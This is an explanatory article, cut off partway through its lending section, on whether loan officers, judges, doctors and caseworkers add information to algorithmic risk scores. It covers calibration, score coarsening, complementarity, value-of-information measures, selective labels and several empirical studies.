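# Do people add information to an algorithmic score, and does it matter how fine the score is?

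## What does it mean for a person to add information to a score?

Lenders, courts and hospitals use statistical models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a defendant will return for trial, or whether a patient has a disease. In many of these settings, a loan officer, judge or doctor sees the estimate and makes the decision, on the assumption that a person will notice things the model has missed. Whether people improve on the estimate is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what counts as an improvement and what the person is compared with.

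*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese lender to small businesses that works this way. For each application, a model analyses more than 20,000 variables, including credit-registry records and the applicant's past borrowing from the company, and produces a report that recommends approval or denial, with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer reads the report, meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and then makes the final decision. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company used the model without loan officers. It brought them back after a regulatory cap on interest rates made the model reject so many applicants that the business could not grow.

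In the simplest version, a loan officer looks at one application and one score, then approves or denies the loan. A score here is a model's estimate for a single case, such as a 60% chance that the applicant will repay.

### Scores, cut-offs and bands

Most credit scores rank people by risk but don't give their probability of default, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024). American bank examiners use this manual chapter, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, wrote in 2007. A FICO score, the best-known kind in the United States, runs from 300 to 850. Someone at 700 is a better risk than someone at 650, but neither score gives the probability of default.

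Lenders turn the ranking into probabilities by calibrating it, which means checking scores against what borrowers went on to do. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart shows that 1 in 20 people with a certain score become bad accounts, but a bank finds that 5 in 20 of its own customers with that score do. The bank most likely needs to recalibrate. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases scored 70% turn out positive. But a calibrated score doesn't necessarily help lenders tell applicants apart. For example, if 60% of all applicants repay, a model that gives every applicant a score of 60% is perfectly calibrated.

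A cut-off is the score at which the decision changes. Some banks approve everyone above it and deny everyone below, while others send people whose scores fall in a range around it to a human reviewer. An override is a final decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The FDIC chapter describes overrides as bringing in information that the scoring system does not consider. It also urges banks to use them with considerable caution, because a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off. The description is generous, because what an override brings in need not be information.

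Scores also differ in granularity, meaning how finely the lender reports them. The CFPB's *Borrower risk profiles* (2026), a set of charts from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sorts FICO scores into five bands:

- deep subprime (below 580)
- subprime (580 to 619)
- near-prime (620 to 659)
- prime (660 to 719)
- super-prime (720 and above)

A loan officer who sees only the band "prime" cannot tell a credit score of 661 from one of 719. Replacing the exact score with its band is called coarsening, and showing the exact score is called full disclosure. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) give two examples from outside lending, a pretrial risk scale from 1 to 6 and a dental platform that shows disease risk as one of three coloured bands instead of a probability. The coarsest useful display shows only whether the score is above or below the cut-off. Because a band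 hides differences that the exact score would show, a person may have more information to add to a band than to an exact score.

### What to compare the person with

Three arrangements matter. In the first, a person decides without a score (the person alone). In the second, the lender applies a cut-off to the score and nobody intervenes (the model alone). In the third, a person sees the score and then decides (the assisted person).

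Many studies compare the assisted person with the person alone. Improvement on this test does not show that the person contributed anything. Suppose an officer is right about 55 applicants in 100 and a model is right about 73. If the officer copies the model every time, her accuracy rises by 18 percentage points, and all of the improvement comes from the model. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the assisted person to do better than both the person alone and the model alone.

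*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, the model alone, and people assisted by the model. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Assisted people did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the person alone and the model alone by 0.23. One of the pooled studies shows how both can be true. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The model was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the model's prediction 69%. Seeing the prediction helped them a great deal, but they would have done better still by always following it. When the same design was used for classifying bird photographs, with a model of the same accuracy, people alone reached 81% and assisted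 people 90%. This is complementarity, because assisted people were more accurate than both people alone and the model alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues call the weaker result "human augmentation" and the stronger one "human-AI synergy". They grant that augmentation is the sensible measure where the law or safety requires a person to decide. But to learn whether the officer improves on the score, we have to compare the two together with the model alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, observe that studies which find a team beating individual people often do not make that comparison.

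A single decision is not enough to establish complementarity. If an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying defaults, approving the loan may still have been the best available choice. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes complementarity as a construct for evaluating decisions afterwards, over many cases, that can't be measured directly while people are deciding.

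### One hundred applicants

Suppose 100 applicants all have a score of 60%, and the score is calibrated, so 60 of them will repay. The lender approves a loan when repayment is more likely than not. Using only the score, the lender approves all 100 and is right 60 times.

Now an officer meets the applicants and sorts them into two groups of 50, those she feels good about and those she does not. In the first group 40 people repay, and in the second 20 do, so the chances of repayment are 80% and 40%. Using both the score and the officer's view, the lender should approve the first group, which is right for the 40 who repay, and deny the second, which is right for the 30 who would have defaulted. The lender then makes 70 right decisions, compared with 60 using the model alone.

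If instead 33 of the first group and 27 of the second repay, the officer's view still predicts repayment, because people she likes repay 66% of the time and the others 54%. But both rates are above one half, so the best policy is still to approve everybody, and the lender is right 60 times, as before. If 30 people in each group repay, her view doesn't help predict repayment once the score is known.

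Residual information is the information about the outcome that a person's judgement adds once the score is known. The officer has it in both the 40-and-20 case and the 33-and-27 case, but it has value for the decision only in the first.

Decision value depends on the stakes as well as on the officer. Suppose the split is still 33 and 27, but a repaid loan now earns the bank 5 units and a default costs it 7. Lending then pays only above a 58% chance of repayment. Approving all 100 applicants brings in 300 and loses 280, a profit of 20. Approving only the better group brings in 165 and loses 119, a profit of 46. The officer's faint impression, which was useless under the earlier stakes, now more than doubles the profit because the cut-off falls between the two groups' repayment rates of 54% and 66%.

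A person can also have residual information and make worse decisions by using it. If the officer in the 33-and-27 case denies everyone in the group she likes less, she is right about 33 of the people she approves and 23 of those she denies. That makes 56 right decisions, four fewer than the model alone. Her impression of the two groups was accurate, but the difference between them was too small to justify denying the second group, because approval was still the right decision for 27 of its 50 members.

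In all of these cases the score stays perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 repay. Yet for the officer in the 40-and-20 case, 60% is the wrong figure for every applicant in front of her. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) focuses on this problem. A score can be calibrated on average over all the views a person might hold but miscalibrated given a particular view. Given that view, a higher score may not even mean a higher true chance of repayment. The paper proves that in some such cases, the natural policy of approving more readily as the score and the person's own confidence rise cannot reach the best decisions.

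### The value of a signal

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the general definition. Let Y be the outcome, and let L be a loss, a number that says how bad each decision is given each outcome. Write L₀ for the lowest expected loss that anyone can reach with no information about the individual case, by making the same decision every time. A signal S is anything that carries information about Y. Its value is

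v(S) = L₀ − min E[L(Y, δ(S))],

where the minimum runs over every possible rule δ for turning the signal into a decision. In words, the value of a signal is the reduction in expected loss when someone uses it optimally. It is never negative, because one can always ignore the signal.

Call the person's own view H and the model's score A. Having both is worth v(H, A), so what the person adds to the score is

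v(H, A) − v(A).

Amin and colleagues mostly work with the reverse difference, v(H, A) − v(H), which is what the model adds to the person. How large either difference can be depends on how much the person and the model rely on the same facts, an overlap that Amin and colleagues model separately.

For the 100 applicants, let the loss be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Everyone has the same score, so v(A) is zero within this group. Approving everybody gives an expected loss of 0.40. In the 40-and-20 case, the officer's view cuts the loss to 0.30, so she adds 0.10. In the other two cases she adds nothing. Across a whole loan book, where scores vary, the person's marginal value is the average of these gains over all score levels.

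Changing the loss changes what the formula measures. If the task is to state a probability rather than to approve or deny, a natural loss is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for not). A signal's value is then how much it reduces the variance of Y. Under log loss, another standard choice, the value is the mutual information between signal and outcome, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Under losses like these, any residual information counts, whether or not it changes a decision. For the 100 applicants, the squared error starts at 0.24, and the two measures differ in the middle row.

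| Repaid, out of 50 and 50 | Best decision | Right decisions | Reduction in wrong-decision rate | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | Approve the first group only | 70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 33 and 27 | Approve everyone | 60 | 0 | 0.0036 |
| 30 and 30 | Approve everyone | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The word "optimally" matters for the model as well as the person. If the lender had set its cut-off at 80%, it would have denied all 100 applicants and been right only 40 times. An officer who saw the same 60% score and approved them all would have been right 60 times. She would have made 20 more correct decisions than the lender's rule using only the information in the score.

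A person's judgment that is useless on its own can also be useful alongside a score. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and a model that each catch 70% of true cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. An alarm from either one, considered alone, means the patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. That is too low to justify treatment if, for example, treatment requires better than even odds. If both raise the alarm and they rely on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%, which is high enough. So a doctor's poor record when working alone does not prove that she has nothing to add to a score.

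All these values measure what an ideal user could gain, and real people gain less. Amin and colleagues prove that for squared error and log loss, a person's actual gain from seeing the model's output equals the model's marginal value minus a penalty for misusing the output. The same arithmetic applies with the roles exchanged. The assisted person beats a well-used score only when her residual information reduces the loss by more than her errors in combining it with the score increase it.

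In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured these quantities on real data. For chest X-rays, with blood-test results as the outcome, radiologists' written reports added information to all five image models they tried. They also studied the detection of deepfakes, videos in which software has altered or replaced a face. There the model's predictions held about 65% of the available information value, and unaided people's judgements held about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the predictions held about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) describe this kind of shortfall as routine, even where the model provides useful signal.

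### Facts, readings and aims

An officer may depart from the score because she has facts the model lacks, because she reads the same facts differently, or because she wants something different from what the model's designers wanted. Hemmer and colleagues call the first two information asymmetry and capability asymmetry, and treat them as the two sources of complementarity.

Facts the model lacks are often soft information, meaning impressions and context that are difficult to record, unlike the hard information in a database. Even a model with 20,000 variables may omit some of it. At the Chinese lender, Chen and colleagues found officers' comments about the borrower's supply chain, whether family members would help with repayment, the story behind a lawsuit, and who had recommended the borrower.

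A person can add a different interpretation of the same facts, because a model needs many past cases to learn a pattern, whereas a person can reason about a rare combination of facts from general knowledge. The person's interpretation may also be clearly worse than the model's estimate.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, show how one might separate knowing additional facts from reading the same facts better. They studied emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom hospitals use a risk score with nine inputs. At most levels of the score, doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still predicted which patients with the same score would suffer an adverse event. This residual information could come from either source, since two patients can get the same score from different inputs, and a doctor might weigh those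 inputs better than the score does. Better weighing can't explain differences among patients with identical inputs, because no rule applied to the same nine values can tell them apart. A doctor who can must be using something else. The evidence from this comparison was weaker, because the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups and most groups held only a handful of people.

Different aims are not information at all. Chen and colleagues looked for officers who had personal ties to the borrower, who lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, or who were deciding late on a Friday with a weekly target to meet. All of these can produce an override, and none says anything about whether the borrower will repay. Aims can be respectable too, as when a bank wants to lend more in a neighbourhood it has neglected. A discussion of credit-scoring overrides in *Perspectives* notes that frequent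 overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own policies or objectives. A count of overrides is therefore poor evidence that officers know more than the model. (The vocabulary does not help. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that some economists use "judgment" to mean a person's preferences over outcomes, where most people would take it to mean skill at predicting them.)

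In the formula, the loss L represents a person's aims, and the signals represent her information. Suppose the officer in the 40-and-20 case thinks that turning away a good borrower is twice as bad as making a bad loan. She would then lend whenever the chance of repayment is above one in three, so she approves both groups and is right 60 times by the bank's count, the same as the model alone. By that count she adds nothing to the model, even though her sorting of the applicants would have allowed 70 right decisions.

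## How can researchers tell whether the person adds anything?

If an officer has residual information, then among applicants with the same score, those she favours will repay more often than those she doubts. The simplest test is to look for this pattern in past cases. A researcher fits one statistical model that predicts repayment from the score and another that also uses the officer's judgement, then compares their predictions on cases not used to fit either model. Separate cases are necessary because any extra variable, even a coin toss, slightly improves the fit to the original data.

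A common version is a regression of the form

log-odds of repayment = a + b × score + c × officer's judgement,

where log-odds are a rescaled probability and the judgement might be 1 for a favourable view and 0 for an unfavourable one. If c is reliably different from zero, the officer's view helps predict repayment even with the score held fixed. An officer whose two groups of 50 repay at 80% and 40% passes this test easily. If the groups repay at 66% and 54%, then 100 applicants are too few, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than one time in five.

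An officer who predicts less accurately than the model may still add information, so comparing their accuracy cannot replace this test. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome is the sum of a recorded factor, an unrecorded factor and some noise. The model has only the recorded factor but uses it precisely. The expert sees both factors but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and her forecasts are also erratic. The model can predict much better than the expert, even though her forecasts contain information about the unrecorded factor that no model fitted to the records could provide.

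### What can go wrong

In lending, the most serious problem is selective labels, which arise because a lender learns about repayment only if it makes the loan. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while consulting for a microlender. Repayment records showed who was right when officers had approved a loan that the model would have denied, but there were no such records when officers had denied a loan that the model would have approved.

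The simple test can hardly work on loans a lender granted, because the officer's decision on all of them was "approve", and something that never varies can't predict repayment. The researcher needs a finer record of what the officer thought, such as a confidence rating or written comments. Studying only granted loans can also make the score look worse than it is. If officers approve low-scoring applicants only when something else about them is impressive, those applicants will repay better than low scorers in general would.

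Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that applicants who look alike in the records would repay at the same rate whether or not they got a loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates under an assumption of this kind, and for some loss functions gives a range of possible answers without it. But the assumption is false if officers use information that isn't in the records to choose among similar-looking applicants, so making it rules out the effect that researchers are trying to detect.

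A lender may also send only doubtful cases to an officer. The results then apply only to those cases, and comparing them with the rest can mislead. For example, if the lender refers applications with inconsistent documents, those loans may default more often whatever the officer does.

Sometimes the decision changes the outcome. A loan officer who distrusts a borrower may charge a higher interest rate, and the larger payments may cause the default she feared. Her judgement will appear to predict default even if it was baseless. In medicine the opposite can happen, since a doctor who correctly spots a dangerous case may treat it so well that her judgement appears wrong.

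The test also doesn't account for aims other than the measured outcome, so loan officers who are following a bank's lending policy may look like poor judges of repayment.

Finally, an officer can pass the test because the score is badly made. If the model uses a recorded fact poorly, such as whether an applicant owns a shop, an officer who just prefers shop owners will improve on the score. The lender could get the same improvement by refitting the model. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to compare applicants with identical records, not just identical scores.

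### Comparing patients who look the same

Alur and colleagues built their test on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, leaving the outcomes where they were.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Compare these counts with the number of errors the doctors really made.

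If the doctors' decisions carry no information beyond the recorded facts, swapping decisions within a pair should not systematically increase errors, and the doctors' actual error count should be typical of the shuffled data. If the doctors made fewer errors than almost all of the shuffles, they were probably using information outside the records. The method doesn't require a theory of how doctors decide.

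Alur and colleagues applied it to the emergency-room data on 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment in hospital, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes. The hospitals' risk score, called the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine inputs and runs from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients scoring 0 or 1 can safely go home.

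| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Right decisions | Adverse cases admitted | Other cases sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate overall than either cut-off, though they missed the fewest dangerous cases. They still passed the test. Swapping two decisions changes the number of errors only if the patients differed in both decision and outcome. Alur and colleagues examined 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, and 44 pairs differed in this way. In 42 of the 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have an adverse outcome and sent the other one home. In the other two, they did the reverse. If the doctors' decisions had been uninformative, the chance of such a result would have been below one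 in a thousand. The doctors might have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not among the nine inputs.

This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something, but it comes from a small number of pairs. It doesn't show which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion, or whether doctors who see the score make better decisions than the score alone would produce. The outcome measure is also open to some doubt, because urgent treatment in hospital counts as an adverse outcome and only admitted patients can receive it. Alur and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment and the data include patients who were sent home and came back.

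Exact matches also become scarce as the records grow more detailed. In their 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues replace identical patients with groups that no model from a chosen family can usefully divide. If X stands for the recorded facts and Y for the outcome, a group S qualifies when

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for every model f in the family, where α is a small tolerance. In words, no model's predictions vary appreciably with the outcome inside the group. If the doctors' decisions do, they contain something that this family of models can't extract. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple regression on the decisions within each group then has a lower squared error than any model in the family, by at least four times the squared covariance between decision and outcome, less an allowance of 2α.

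When the family was small decision trees, the bleeding patients fell into seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still carried information within those groups. Adding the decisions reduced the squared error modestly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, on 724 patients kept back for checking, and chance could explain the difference.

A hospital might do better to consult doctors only where they help most. Alur and colleagues describe one policy that lets doctors decide for a single group of patients and automates the other 86% of cases. It would admit 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77.0% under the doctors. But it would catch only 97.4% of adverse cases, below the 99% expected under guidelines. This was also one of 2,187 possible policies compared on the same 724 patients, so its results may overstate how well it would perform.

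### What a decision leaves unused

The tests so far ask whether a person knows something that the model doesn't. One can also ask what the person had available and failed to use. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, start from the idea that any information a person uses should show up as variation in her decisions. They therefore treat the decisions themselves as a signal, and calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain by adding another signal to them:

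unused value of V = R(D, V) − R(D).

Here D is the person's decision, V is some other information, and R is the highest average payoff anyone could get using the signals in brackets.

Suppose an officer approves 60 applicants, of whom 45 repay, and denies 40, of whom 16 would have repaid. Her decisions are right for 69 of the 100 applicants. Now suppose ten of the applicants she approved were facing lawsuits, and only two of those ten repaid. Someone who followed her decisions but denied those ten would be right 75 times. The lawsuit records therefore held information that the officer had not used and that would have led to six more right decisions per hundred.

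Guo and colleagues fit one model that predicts the outcome from the person's decisions and another that also uses the extra signal. They choose the best action under each model and average the difference in payoff. A small difference can mean either that the signal was useless or that the person had already used it. Some signals are useful only in combination, so in the 2024 version they average each signal's contribution over every possible set of the others.

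For the deepfake videos, the measure showed that people largely failed to use a flickering face as a clue, although it was useful and the model used it well. Seeing the model's prediction only partly helped. Assisted people's answers still held much less information than the predictions they had seen. Consistent overconfidence can't explain this loss, and recoding the answers couldn't have recovered it, because the measure already assumes an ideal reader who would correct for any consistent bias.

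Guo and colleagues then checked whether the measure predicts which model will help people more. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so participants could not interpret them. This model offered far more information that people's own estimates lacked. It reduced their average error by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the other, so people gained little of its theoretical advantage. The difference between the models was larger, 6.94 against 5.31, when the display also highlighted the facts that contributed the new information.

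### Experiments with missing outcomes

These calculations can't show whether loans that were never made would have been repaid. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues get around part of this problem by randomising whether the decision-maker sees the model's recommendation. A person still makes every decision, so researchers can use this design even where the law forbids automation.

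Suppose 1,000 loan applicants are randomly assigned to officers who see no score, and another 1,000 to officers who see one. The first officers make 480 loans that are repaid and 120 that default. The second make 510 that are repaid and 110 that default. Because assignment was random, both groups contained about the same number of applicants who would repay, so the officers with scores must have turned away about 30 fewer of them, even though nobody knows how many either set of officers turned away. By the same reasoning, the officers with scores refused about ten more applicants who would have defaulted, which makes about 40 more correct decisions in all.

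The trick does not work for evaluating the model alone. D'Amour explains that the problem is the applicants whom the officers refused but the model would have accepted. If there are 50 of them, the model might have made anywhere from 50 fewer to 50 more right decisions than the officers. Combining the two halves of the experiment narrows this range but can't eliminate it. So an experiment like this can show clearly that the score helps the officers, but leave uncertain whether the officers improve on the score.

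### Strict and lenient judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a different way to compare people with a model when outcomes are missing. In New York City, judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and state law requires them to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict this risk, using a working set of about 555,000 cases.

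Here too, outcomes are missing only for defendants whom judges jailed. If the model would jail someone whom a judge released, the records show what that person did. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore began with the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9% of defendants, and had the model choose additional people to jail from among those the judges had released. They could then compare the results with those of stricter judges, because judges in the same courthouse and period saw similar mixes of defendants.

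The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. The model could have reduced failures by 20.1% by jailing the same number of extra people, or matched the judges' reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more. The judges chose the extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, jailing low-risk defendants while releasing many high-risk ones.

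The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model decides every case. Failures to appear would fall by up to 24.8% with no change in the number jailed, or the number jailed would fall by 42.0% with no more failures to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues had to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released, and they based their guesses on released defendants who looked similar. They then tried the worst-case assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. Under that assumption, the model still achieved more than half of the reduction in failures to appear and 44% of the reduction in the number jailed.

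Judges might also have been pursuing other aims, a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. They checked the obvious aims and found that, with the same number of people in jail, the model's choices would also have cut re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for violent crimes by 15%.

A judge may rank defendants worse than a model does and still know something useful, so the main comparison can't show whether the judges had anything to add. Kleinberg and colleagues came closer with another check. They fitted a model to people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict the behaviour of people released by stricter ones. If the stricter judges had been good at spotting hidden risks among similar-looking defendants, the people they released should have behaved better than predicted. On average, they behaved about as predicted. However, the judges were not reacting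 to the new model and had only a six-item checklist to help them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, later developed methods for evaluating the overrides themselves.

### A hotline with faulty scores

A data error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to see what people do when a score is wrong. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of real values, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

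In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. Most of the errors were small. Staff investigated nearly 60% of cases that showed a score between 11 and 15 but should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of other cases showing the same scores. If staff had blindly followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been equal. The investigations also seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the underestimated cases that staff investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

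Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake, which is a real difference, but they still investigated most of the mislabelled cases.

The simplest explanation is that the staff could look up the correct records. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff still had the full database and the call itself, and had learned to do the job before there was a score. They may have been supplying information that a working score would already have included. That is a valuable safeguard and a good reason to let people see the underlying data, but it isn't evidence that they would improve on the correct score. The errors also weren't random. A missing family history lowers the score most where there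 is a lot of history, and those are the cases in which staff had the most to find.

### Why one needs records of both together

Even a lender that knew a great deal about its officers and its model separately might not be able to combine their estimates reliably. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn calibrated estimates from people and models into a yes-or-no decision. They prove that if a rule is never less accurate than the least accurate party, it must, in effect, always follow the same party. Averaging the estimates can therefore be less accurate than every party alone, and so can deferring to whichever party is more confident.

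An example with 150 applicants shows how averaging can fail:

| Officer's estimate | Model's score | Applicants | Number who repay | Decision by average | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 | Approve | Approve |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 0 | Approve | Deny |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 0 | Approve | Deny |
| 40% | 40% | 30 | 20 | Deny | Approve |

The officer and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 applicants to whom the officer gives an 80% chance, 80 repay, and of the 50 to whom she gives 40%, 20 repay. The same is true of the model. Each alone would be right 110 times, and averaging their estimates would lower that to 90. But a lender that had kept a table like this one could use the last column and be right 140 times. It could not learn how to do this from the officer's record and the model's record taken separately.

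The theorem shows that calibration isn't enough to guarantee that averaging works. It doesn't show that averaging usually fails. The one exception is complete certainty, because a calibrated officer who gives an applicant no chance of repaying is right whatever the score. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes. An estimate of 95% isn't safe in the same way, because it may be badly wrong in exactly the cases where the other party disagrees.

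Peng and colleagues say that successful methods for combining judgements either rely on the parties' errors being independent or learn how the parties' estimates and the outcomes are related. An officer and a model often work from much the same application, so a lender can't assume their errors are independent. To learn the relationship instead, it needs the officer's estimate, the model's score and the outcome for the same applicants.

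## Do loan officers improve on a credit model?

Few published studies of lending have records like these. Comparing officers and a model that work separately is easier, and the model did better in two large comparisons.

Between 2011 and 2015, a Chinese lender made more than 30,000 small-business loans without a scoring model. Borrowers all paid roughly the same interest rate and management usually set the term, so loan officers mainly decided how much to lend. They read each borrower's file and could phone the borrower to ask questions. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, trained a model on some of these loans to predict repayment from the file alone, then applied it to the others. Giving the larger loans to borrowers the model rated more likely to repay would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

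The officers had the same files but used much less of the information in them. Liu identified 147 variables that helped predict repayment, while officers' decisions reflected only 25 to 56. Officers also cut loans by more than the risk justified when a borrower's accounts contained very bad figures. Such figures did help predict default, appearing in the accounts of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not.

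*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports a similar result for car loans, from an experiment that randomly assigned 140,000 applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. According to the published version, the underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. The gap was also wider around underwriting thresholds where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

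However, Jansen and colleagues explain that the lender gave its human underwriters guidelines that simplified turning a credit score, an income and other risk factors into a price. Some of the gap may therefore come from the guidelines rather than the underwriters' judgement.

Neither comparison settles whether officers can add information to a model, because an officer who reads files badly may still learn something useful on the phone.

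Liu's data suggest that even officers who did much worse than the model had information that was missing from the files. Liu also fitted a model of each officer, which predicted how much the officer would lend to a borrower with a given file. The file can't explain the difference between this prediction and the actual loan, so Liu treats the difference as soft information. It strongly predicted how the loans turned out. The measure is imperfect, because the size of a loan can affect repayment, and a model that imitates an officer imperfectly will leave some hard information in the difference.

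Officers also seem to have chosen sensibly when to look for soft information. They gathered more of it after seeing an extreme figure in the accounts, the same kind of figure that led them to lend too little. Liu's explanation is that phone calls take effort and are most useful when the officer needs to know whether a surprising figure means anything.

Researchers can learn whether this kind of information improves on a score only by studying officers who see the score and can depart from it. Four studies have tried to do this.

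### Suppliers with a slider

A supplier gives trade credit when it lets a business customer take goods now and pay later. Credit2B, an American company, gives suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit line for each customer. Both come from a neural network that predicts whether the customer will pay late.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment on this platform with 428 suppliers and close to 500,000 customers. They gave a random half of the suppliers a slider that started at the recommended credit line and could move up or down. They instructed these suppliers to use it to bring in their expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw the same scores and recommendations without the slider.

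The slider made suppliers' departures from the recommended credit lines grow by 18% more than those of the other group. Suppliers with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without giving more overall.

This helps the researchers because moving credit between customers improves a supplier's results only if the supplier picks the right ones. Suppose a supplier divides its credit equally between two customers, one of whom pays 10% of the money late and the other 30%, so that 20% arrives late overall. Giving the first customer 70% of the credit would lower the late share to 16%, while giving the second customer 70% would raise it to 24%. Moving credit at random would gain nothing on average. The design also reduces the selective-labels problem, since a customer whose credit line shrinks can still buy on credit and leave a payment record.

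Customers of suppliers with the slider later improved in both payment behaviour and credit scores, relative to customers of the other group. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For public companies, and for private firms with social media accounts, Costello and colleagues found no difference between the two groups of suppliers. They conclude that the model now uses data well beyond financial statements, which leaves less for a supplier's personal knowledge of its customers to add.

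The suppliers also used the slider to compete. When several suppliers wanted the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, but their sales orders later grew more. The credit model was built only to predict late payment, while a supplier may be willing to accept some late payment in return for more business.

The experiment's main weakness is that it did not test the model alone. Suppliers without the slider still made their own decisions and did not have to follow the recommendation, so the experiment compares people who had more discretion with people who had less. Costello and colleagues say they were not testing people against machines. If the suppliers without sliders were already making their most valuable adjustments, the experiment understates what people add. It might also overstate what they add, because being told to use their expertise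 could prompt suppliers to look at each customer more carefully, even without a slider.

The experiment was short, so it can't show whether the gains lasted. A later credit score is also an indirect measure of success, since it can rise before the customer starts paying bills any sooner. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board, which the paper discloses. Still, random assignment makes this the best evidence from lending that people's adjustments to a score contain information. The experiment also suggests that most of this information is about borrowers on whom the model has little data.

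### Officers at the Chinese small-business lender

Chen and colleagues asked more directly whether officers' decisions earned more than the model's recommendations would have. They examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers at the Chinese lender approved in 2024. The company assigned applications to officers at random, so no officer could choose easy cases.

The model had recommended denying 61% of these loans. That is a high rate of overrides, but the company had brought officers back partly to approve applicants the model rejected.

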